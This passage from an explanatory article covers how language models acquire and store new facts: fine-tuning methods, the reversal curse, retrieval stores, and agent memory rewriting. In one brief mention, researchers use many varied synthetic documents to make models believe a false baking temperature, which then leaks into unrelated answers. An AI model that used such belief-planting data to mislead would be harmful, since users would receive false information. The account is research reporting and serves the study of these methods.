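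Because the facts are discarded, they don't have to be true. For the longer tasks, Liu and colleagues used only invented people and diseases, with five versions of the knowledge module for each. One version might contain a person's birth year and another only the birthplace, and the skill module had to write a biography that matched the attached version. This would not work with real people, since the model might have learned the missing facts in pretraining.

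The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on real subjects:

| Training | Claims in biographies | Claims in medical summaries | Short questions (PopQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on real data | 32.7% | 69.9% | 46.4% |
| Only familiar real examples | 41.2% | 65.9% | 45.3% |
| Prereq-Tune's data without the knowledge module | 15.4% | 64.4% | 45.0% |
| Prereq-Tune | 45.3% | 74.4% | 47.9% |

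The third and fourth rows are the most informative. The same invented biographies more than halved the model's accuracy during ordinary fine-tuning but improved it when the model had learned the facts beforehand. Selecting familiar examples, as Ghosal and colleagues recommend, helped with biographies but slightly hurt the other two tasks.

The skill module seems to depend on whatever knowledge is attached. The researchers made two new knowledge modules with conflicting facts about invented people. Mira Telka, for example, was an astrophysicist in one and an architect in the other. The model gave the answer that matched the attached module about 95% of the time. With no knowledge module, it correctly answered only 4% of questions about the invented facts from its training, the same as a model that had never seen them. After ordinary fine-tuning on those facts, the model correctly answered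 58%.

Prereq-Tune also made biographies shorter, with an average of 16 claims instead of 21, although it still did better when the researchers compared answers of similar length. In a version that taught the model to say "I don't know", the model was still too cautious and declined about a third of the questions it could have answered.

A more basic problem with avoiding unfamiliar facts is that the model doesn't learn them. Filtering too strictly would also remove the partly known facts that were the most useful training examples in the experiments by Gekhman and colleagues.

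### Why one statement is not enough

When the goal of training is to teach the facts themselves, the usual problem is that the model learns them too narrowly. A model fine-tuned on "B's mother is A" often can't say who A's son is. Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse, and it became a well-known example of how little a model can infer from a sentence it has memorised.

The associative memory suggests that this happens because training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" stores the film under the key for the name, but not the name under the key for the film. The model must have the second association to say who directed the film.

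In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on Gemini 1.5 Flash with descriptions of invented celebrities. After fine-tuning on sentences that began with the name, the model almost never picked the right name for a description. Whatever the question, it tended to choose names that had come at the end of other training sentences. But when the researchers put the whole training set in the prompt, it was almost always right. The model could therefore use the information in the sentences, but fine-tuning did not store it in a form that worked in both directions.

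Lampinen and colleagues then tested facts that belong together. They took a real hierarchy of 110 kinds of animals and objects and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense, so that "dogs are mammals" became "gruds are abmes". They trained the model on 2,200 short articles about this world. This time, fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversed facts. They suggest that the model could also use other facts to infer the answer. For example, a model that has seen "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" has some reason to link eagles with birds, even if it never saw "eagles are birds".

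This is some of the best evidence that a coherent body of knowledge makes each fact in it easier for a language model to use. In a harder test from the same study, for some categories the training text gave only the parent category, and the model had to infer everything that followed from it. McClelland's small network had passed a similar test by inferring a trout's body parts from the fact that a trout is a fish. Gemini did very poorly after fine-tuning, and putting the articles in the prompt barely helped.

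### Writing out the connections

If a model can draw a conclusion from text in its prompt but not from its weights, a developer can prompt it for such conclusions and then train it on them. Lampinen and colleagues did this by asking a model to rephrase and reverse individual sentences, and by giving it the whole training set along with one document and asking what followed from the two together. Fine-tuning on the original text plus these additions worked much better than fine-tuning on the original text alone, and in many cases better than having the text in the prompt. The additions even helped with rephrased versions of facts the model had trained on directly. The categories with only one known fact remained difficult.

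In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) have a model come up with its own strategies for studying a set of documents and then train on the resulting text. A model with 8 billion weights that studied the relevant Wikipedia pages this way answered 66% of a set of questions from SimpleQA, compared with about 16% for ordinary fine-tuning on the pages. On FinanceBench, a set of financial questions, the method scored 26% and ordinary fine-tuning about 10%.

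These are large improvements, but the model still got about a third of the first set and three quarters of the second wrong, even though it had studied the documents the questions came from. More text about a claim also doesn't make the claim more likely to be true. Slocum and colleagues used the same basic approach, many varied documents about one claim, to make models believe that cakes bake best at 450°F.

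### Leading up to a surprise

Extra text can also reduce the damage a new fact does elsewhere. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, "stepping-stone" augmentation made unexpected words spread less by rewriting the text to lead up to each one with an explanation and a closely related term.

The sentence "Joy is most often associated with the colour vermilion" could be rewritten with stepping stones as "Joy is most often associated with a warm colour, a bright red with a hint of orange, known as vermilion." As an invented example, suppose a model gives "vermilion" a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the original sentence. In the new one, it might give "warm" 1 in 20, "bright red with a hint of orange" 1 in 50, and "vermilion" 1 in 10. These probabilities still multiply to 1 in 10,000, so the statement as a whole is just as surprising, but no single step is below 1 in 1,000,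 roughly where Sun and colleagues saw words begin to spread.

The researchers applied the method to the 48 texts that had caused the most spreading. It reduced the spread more than plain rewording or adding the consequences of the claim, and the models still learned the original sentence. But the score tracks only the final word, so the test would not have detected "red" or "orange" if they had started to appear in descriptions of sand instead.

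Sun and colleagues also found a remedy that doesn't require changing the text. They were testing whether a few large weight changes could account for what a model learns. As they expected, keeping only the largest 15% of the changes preserved both the new fact and its spread. When they kept only the next-largest changes instead, the spread decreased. They then reversed the usual practice of keeping the largest changes. They trained for 20 steps, undid the largest 8% of the changes and kept the rest. In PaLM 2, this reduced the median spread by 96%, while the model kept most of what it had learned about the new text and predicted Wikipedia articles as well as before. Undoing only 4% of the changes made little difference. Results were similar in Gemma and Llama, so a fluke is unlikely, but nobody has a good explanation for why the largest changes matter so much more for the spread than for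 the fact itself.

### Teaching the schema before the fact

The obvious way to adapt the Edinburgh rat experiments to a language model would be to teach it the general structure of a subject before the individual facts. None of these language-model experiments tests that directly.

Some of them come close. Lampinen's nonsense hierarchy was a schema, but the model learned the structure and the individual facts at the same time. *Gradual Learning* ordered the training by how well the model knew each fact, not by how the facts fit together. Li and colleagues found that 77% of the names and answers that moved from WeaklyKnown to MaybeKnown had a link to something in the first round of training, but they don't report the figure for items that failed to improve, so the links may not explain the improvement. A stepping-stone sentence goes from the familiar to the new, but only within that sentence.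 Zucchet and colleagues came closest to a positive result when they saw a benefit from starting with a small group of people, but the model mainly gained a way of looking up facts about a name.

Researchers also disagree about the order in which to train on facts. Ghosal and colleagues suggest training on well-known facts before obscure ones, while Dang and colleagues got good results by putting familiar facts last. Both could be right, since a schema might need to come first to help the model learn, and familiar facts might need to come last to repair the damage.

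A proper test would need an invented subject, such as the nonsense hierarchy, because a pretrained model already has schemas for most real ones. One copy of a model would train on articles that describe the hierarchy consistently, and a second copy would train on the same articles with the links between categories and properties periodically reshuffled, like the room where the rats' flavours kept changing places. Both copies would then learn the same new facts. Some would follow from the hierarchy, some would be arbitrary, such as an animal's code number, and some would break one of the hierarchy's rules. The new names would need the same average key overlap with the old ones in every group, or the experiment would measure similarity again.

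If the rat result carries over, the first copy should learn the facts that follow from the hierarchy in fewer steps and with less damage, while both copies should take about equally long to learn the code numbers. A third copy could be trained on the new facts first and the consistent articles afterwards, and tested at the same delay after the new facts as the others. If it did just as well as the first copy, developers would need to include the structure in the training text but would not need to teach it first.

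## Keeping new facts outside the weights

The methods described so far all put new facts into a model's weights, where they can disturb old ones. A developer can instead save the new facts as text in a fast store outside the model, much as the brain first stores a new memory in the hippocampus.

### Fast stores for language models

The most common way to give a model new facts without changing its weights is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A program cuts documents into passages and uses a separate neural network to turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its content. When a user asks a question, the program computes the question's embedding, finds the passages with the most similar embeddings and adds them to the prompt. According to the survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), RAG is now the default way for companies to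 answer questions about documents outside the developer's training data.

AI agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks, often also keep memory files. An agent writes notes during one task and reads them in a later one.

Like the hippocampus, both kinds of store can record something after a single exposure and retrieve the whole record from a fragment, such as a question. But the hippocampus gives similar events distinct representations, while embeddings are useful because they represent similar passages similarly. Ordinary retrieval also has no counterpart to hippocampal replay. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Interference Gap*, suggest that the lack of replay partly explains why retrieval systems confuse similar passages.

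### What the slow learner should keep

It is not obvious why a learner should ever move a fact to its slow store if it can already recall the fact from its fast one. In *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one that studied vermilion, used three connected networks to work out when the move helps.

The "teacher" represents the world. It turns 100 inputs into one output by a fixed rule and then adds random noise. The "student" represents the neocortex and must learn the rule, starting with all its weights at zero. The "notebook" represents the hippocampus. It has 2,000 units and immediately stores each experience as a random pattern of 100 active units, which it can later replay to the student.

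The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) measures how predictable the world is:

SNR = σ_w² / σ_ε²

Here σ_w² is the variation in the output due to the rule, and σ_ε² is the variation due to noise. The rule accounts for 80% of the variation at an SNR of 4 and about 5% at an SNR of 0.05.

The notebook recalled its 100 stored examples accurately from the start but did badly on new inputs, because a new input is almost never close to a stored one. The student did better on new inputs as it learned. Without noise, more replay always helped. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 4, the student improved for a while and then got worse, because it began to reproduce the noise in its examples. In very unpredictable worlds, any replay could do harm.

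A simplified case with one weight and one experience shows why. The right value of the weight is *w*, but the notebook recorded *w* + ε, which includes noise. Suppose replay moves the student a fraction *f* of the way from zero to the recorded value. The average squared error of its weight is then

error = (1 − *f*)²σ_w² + *f*²σ_ε²

The first term is what the student has not yet learned, and the second is the noise it has picked up. The error is smallest at *f* = SNR/(1 + SNR). The table assumes that the two sources of variation add up to 1, as in the simulations:

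| SNR | Best *f* | Error with no replay | Error at the best *f* | Error after full copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

In the least predictable world, copying the memory in full is about 20 times worse than learning nothing.

Sun and colleagues therefore propose that a memory should consolidate only as far as this improves predictions about new situations, with the rest staying in the notebook. *New theory better explains how the brain stores memories* (2023), a summary by the researchers' institute, Janelia, explains that consolidation in this theory creates a new, more general memory instead of copying the old one.

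A learner does not know in advance how predictable its world is, but it can estimate this. It could hold back some memories from replay and stop replaying the others when its predictions about the held-back ones get worse. It could also measure how fast it learns at first, since early learning is faster when the world is more predictable. Sun and colleagues doubt that the brain does exactly either.

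The theory could explain why hippocampal damage spares old memories in some studies and destroys them in others. Memories of predictable things would have moved to the neocortex, while the rest would depend on the hippocampus permanently. But nobody yet knows how to measure how predictable a real experience is, so this explanation relies on assumptions about those studies.

### Predictability and schema fit

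Sun and colleagues imagine a girl who spends a day at a lake with her father. She sees birds swimming and catching fish, and her father's shirt happens to match the strawberries they pick. The birds' behaviour should consolidate because it will help her predict what other birds do. The colour match has no such predictive use, so it should stay in her memory of that day, even though a red shirt fits what she knows about clothes.

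A fact can also be arbitrary yet predictable. Nothing about the name "Paris" suggests that it is the capital of France, but the statement is always true. Under the theory, such a fact is free of noise, so a learner should consolidate it fully.

Whether a fact belongs in the slow store therefore depends on its predictability, while schema fit affects how quickly and safely a learner can put it there. If Bergadena were a real town, the country it belongs to would be as stable a fact as the capital of France, and the rule would favour storing it in the weights despite the risk to what the model knows about Milan. The location of a meeting in room 4 next Thursday fits an office schema very well but is useless by Friday. This suggests that developers should train models on stable facts and general patterns, and keep prices, schedules and other short-lived details outside the weights. Sun and colleagues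 tested mostly small linear networks, so this suggestion goes well beyond their evidence.

Frequency is a poor substitute for predictability. According to the theory, a brain should consolidate common misinformation less than a rare statement from a reliable source. Ordinary training tends to do the reverse, because each repetition of a statement changes the weights again.

### Retrieval compared with fine-tuning

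*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia et al., 2023), an early comparison of the two methods, tested them on existing knowledge and recent news. Retrieval did better than further training on raw text, although training on several paraphrases of each fact narrowed the gap.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, used questions that require more than one fact. They collected Wikipedia descriptions of events from 2024, after the training data of their three models ended, and had other language models write multiple-choice questions about them. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%:

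| Model | No new information | Further training on the text | Retrieval | Fine-tuning on questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 32% | 65% | 81% |
| Llama 2 7B | 28% | 33% | 67% | 83% |
| Llama 2 7B Instruct | 33% | 39% | 75% | 88% |

Fine-tuning on questions did best, but in an unfair comparison. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training questions and GPT-4 wrote the test questions, both from the same short passages, so some test questions may have been nearly the same as training questions. The model may also have learned how right answers written by a language model differ from wrong ones. Test questions about events left out of the training would separate these possibilities.

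The comparison may also understate what further training on text can do. Yang and colleagues trained only a small number of added weights in the attention layers, and Kaplan and colleagues found that a model learned almost no new facts when only its attention layers changed. With better methods, training can do nearly as well as a perfect lookup, as it did in the self-distillation experiment on natural disasters.

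A real system has to find the right document first. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists several ways this can go wrong. Cutting a document into passages can split up the evidence, the search may miss something important, and the prompt may not have room for all the passages it finds. If the system finds the wrong passage, the model may faithfully repeat it.

Retrieval can also help models use information that was already in their training data. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 30 million to 3 billion weights from scratch and gave them searchable stores of web text. Some stores contained only text that was not in a model's pretraining data, and others contained text that was. For the larger models, the pretraining text provided 72 to 92% of the benefit of the new text. Most of the benefit for these models therefore came from making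 information easier to reach.

The store did not have to be very large. A store with one token per model weight gave a typical model 91% of the largest improvement, and expanding it to up to 20 times that size added little. On multiple-choice questions, retrieval raised accuracy most for larger, more thoroughly trained models. But all the models were small, and the tests included general science and common sense as well as obscure facts, so a company with many specialised documents might need a larger store.

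### Confusing similar passages

Keeping new facts in an external store avoids interference in the weights, but similar facts can still compete when a system looks one up. Psychologists study this kind of competition in people through the "fan effect", in which learning more facts about a person or thing makes it harder to retrieve any one of them.

Guo, Wu and Yiu compared 112 participants with three retrieval systems. The participants studied 60 sentences such as "The lawyer is in the park", in which each person appeared in one, two or four places. After two minutes of arithmetic, they judged whether sentences were ones they had studied or new combinations of the same people and places. The retrieval systems received a name and had to rank a particular sentence about that person first.

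| Facts about the same person | People | Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 94% |
| 2 | 82% | 76% |
| 4 | 72% | 58% |
| 8 | not tested | 45% |

DPR, a standard system that compares embeddings, did slightly better than humans when there was one fact about each person and much worse when there were four. It also made more false alarms. When the competing sentences were very similar to the right one, the false alarm rate was 41% for DPR and 23% for humans. When they were dissimilar, the rates were 12% and 8%.

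However, people and DPR did different tasks. People saw a whole sentence and judged whether it was old or new. When DPR received only "lawyer", it had no obvious reason to prefer one sentence about the lawyer to another, so some of its errors may reflect an ambiguous query.

Guo and colleagues also fitted a formula to the results:

*d*′(*f*) = *d*′(1) − *a* ln *f*

Here *d*′ measures how well a person or system separates the right memory from its competitors, *f* is the number of facts about the same person, and a larger *a* means more interference. The reported values of *a* are 0.41 for people, 0.67 for DPR and 0.44 for HippoRAG, a system modelled on the hippocampus. These values are hard to interpret because they do not match the other results. People's measured *d*′ fell by 1.17 between one fact and four, but *a* = 0.41 implies a fall of only 0.57.

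HippoRAG picks out the people, places and things in each text, links them in a graph, and searches by following the links from the ones mentioned in the question. It seemed to have less interference than DPR, but this may not be because it imitates the hippocampus. Guo and colleagues suggest comparing it with another graph-based system that does not imitate it.

This interference is easier to repair than forgetting in the weights. When a search returns the wrong sentence about the lawyer, the right one is still in the store, and a more specific question or a better search method may find it. If fine-tuning changes a model's answer about Milan, a developer may have to train the model again.

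### When an agent rewrites its memory

Besides keeping records, many agents use a language model after each task to condense what happened into general lessons and revise earlier ones. This resembles consolidation, except that the result is text and the weights stay the same. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that repeated revision can leave an agent worse off than if it had no memory.

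The researchers' clearest test used 19 ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver works out a rule from example grids of coloured squares and applies it to a new grid. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 without any memory. They then gave the model the correct solutions and had it write lessons from them. It still solved every puzzle when it wrote lessons about all of them together, but only 53% by the tenth round when it revised its lessons after each puzzle.

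Zhang and colleagues chose puzzles the model had already solved, so some of those first successes may have been luck. But the same luck would have affected the version that wrote all its lessons together, and that version lost no accuracy. In ten runs on a larger set of 33 puzzles, average accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds of revision.

To find out which part of the process did the damage, the researchers restricted what the model could do at each update. The table shows its accuracy after 400 steps:

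| What the model does after each puzzle | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrites its existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Adds lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes lessons but never edits them | 64.0% |
| Adds lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keeps the full records and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

Some information disappeared as soon as the model condensed a record. Rewriting made this worse, and so did letting old lessons influence new ones.

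Some lessons failed because they combined puzzles that needed different methods, and others because they lost the conditions under which they applied. In a simulated household, for example, lessons from one task misled the agent on a similar one because only one of the tasks involved cleaning an object before putting it away. When the agent saw only one narrow type of puzzle, its lessons worked for exact repeats but failed on simple variations. In Sun and colleagues' terms, the memory had absorbed details that did not help with new cases.

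More capable models also declined when they could manage their own memory files freely. All four models tested improved at first and then got worse. After 400 steps, GPT-5.5 scored 68%, compared with 78% without memory, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 18%, compared with 28%. GLM 5.2 ended where it had started, at 22%. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from a peak of 58% to 48%, still above the 40% it scored without memory.

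Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the original records and writing lessons only occasionally. When GPT-5.4 could choose between keeping, deleting and condensing records, it mostly kept them, and this worked better than forcing it to condense them. But as records accumulate, an agent that works for years will eventually need some way to condense them. The experiments concerned lessons about how to do things, which are much easier to distort than a note of a customer's new address.

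### Choosing where to keep a fact

A model can often do more with a fact in its prompt than with the same fact learned from a single training sentence. Lampinen and colleagues showed, for instance, that a model can usually reverse a fact given in its prompt. An outside store can also hold both an old fact and its replacement, each with a date, so a correction does not have to overwrite anything.

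But a fact in a store has no effect unless the system looks it up. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on a false baking temperature, and it used that temperature even when estimating a maintenance budget. A search for information relevant to the budget might never have found a document about cakes. Knowledge in the weights can influence an answer without anyone realising that it is relevant, which is helpful if the knowledge is true but harmful if it is false.

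Accuracy also depends on where information appears in the prompt. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which models were about 20 percentage points less accurate when the relevant information was in the middle of a long prompt than when it was at either end.

Retrieval also adds computation to every question. Yang and colleagues added four passages of up to 1,000 tokens to each question, so a million questions would require the model to read up to 4 billion extra tokens. Training takes more computation at the start and little afterwards, but every later correction requires another round of training and more tests for side effects. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a compromise in which developers convert documents into removable sets of weights, such as LoRA modules, so the documents no longer take up space in the prompt.

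Outside stores are much easier to check than weights. A user can see which passage the model received, and a developer can correct or delete it without retraining. Singh and colleagues point out that when facts are in the weights, updates are expensive and it is difficult to trace where an answer came from. But deleting a fact from a store does not always remove it completely, because the model may have learned it in pretraining or an agent may have worked it into a lesson in another file.

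### Updating models after release

In late 2026, released models usually still kept the same weights and received newer facts through the prompt. MIT News had described this limit a year earlier, when it reported on SEAL, a research method in which a model writes its own training data and decides how to learn from it.

In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented a way to move new knowledge into the weights in stages. According to IT之家's *告别知识截止日* (2026), a Chinese news report, the model first keeps new information in short-term memory while it is "awake". During "sleep", it stops taking input and transfers the information to its long-term weights, partly by adding new weights to avoid overwriting old knowledge. It then "dreams" by generating practice examples, selecting some of them and training on those. In tests where the model learned previously unseen languages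 one after another, its earlier performance hardly declined. Google did not announce this research result as a feature of a released product.

Anthropic also uses the word "dreaming", but for work on an agent's memory. *The components of agent memory* (Anthropic, November 2026) starts from the role of the hippocampus and presents dreaming as a way for Claude to organise its memories and correct mistakes. According to Anthropic, the difficulty is that an agent has to decide what to remember before it knows what it will need. The experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that such a process is safer if it works from the original records than if it keeps rewriting its own summaries.

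Regularly updating the weights would also make models harder to audit. In *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, a column for the search industry, Forrester (2026) argues that the knowledge cutoff would become a schedule that outsiders cannot see. Two people who asked the same model the same question a week apart could get different answers, with no document to show what had changed. To investigate, an auditor would need saved copies of the weights from both dates and a record of the training in between.
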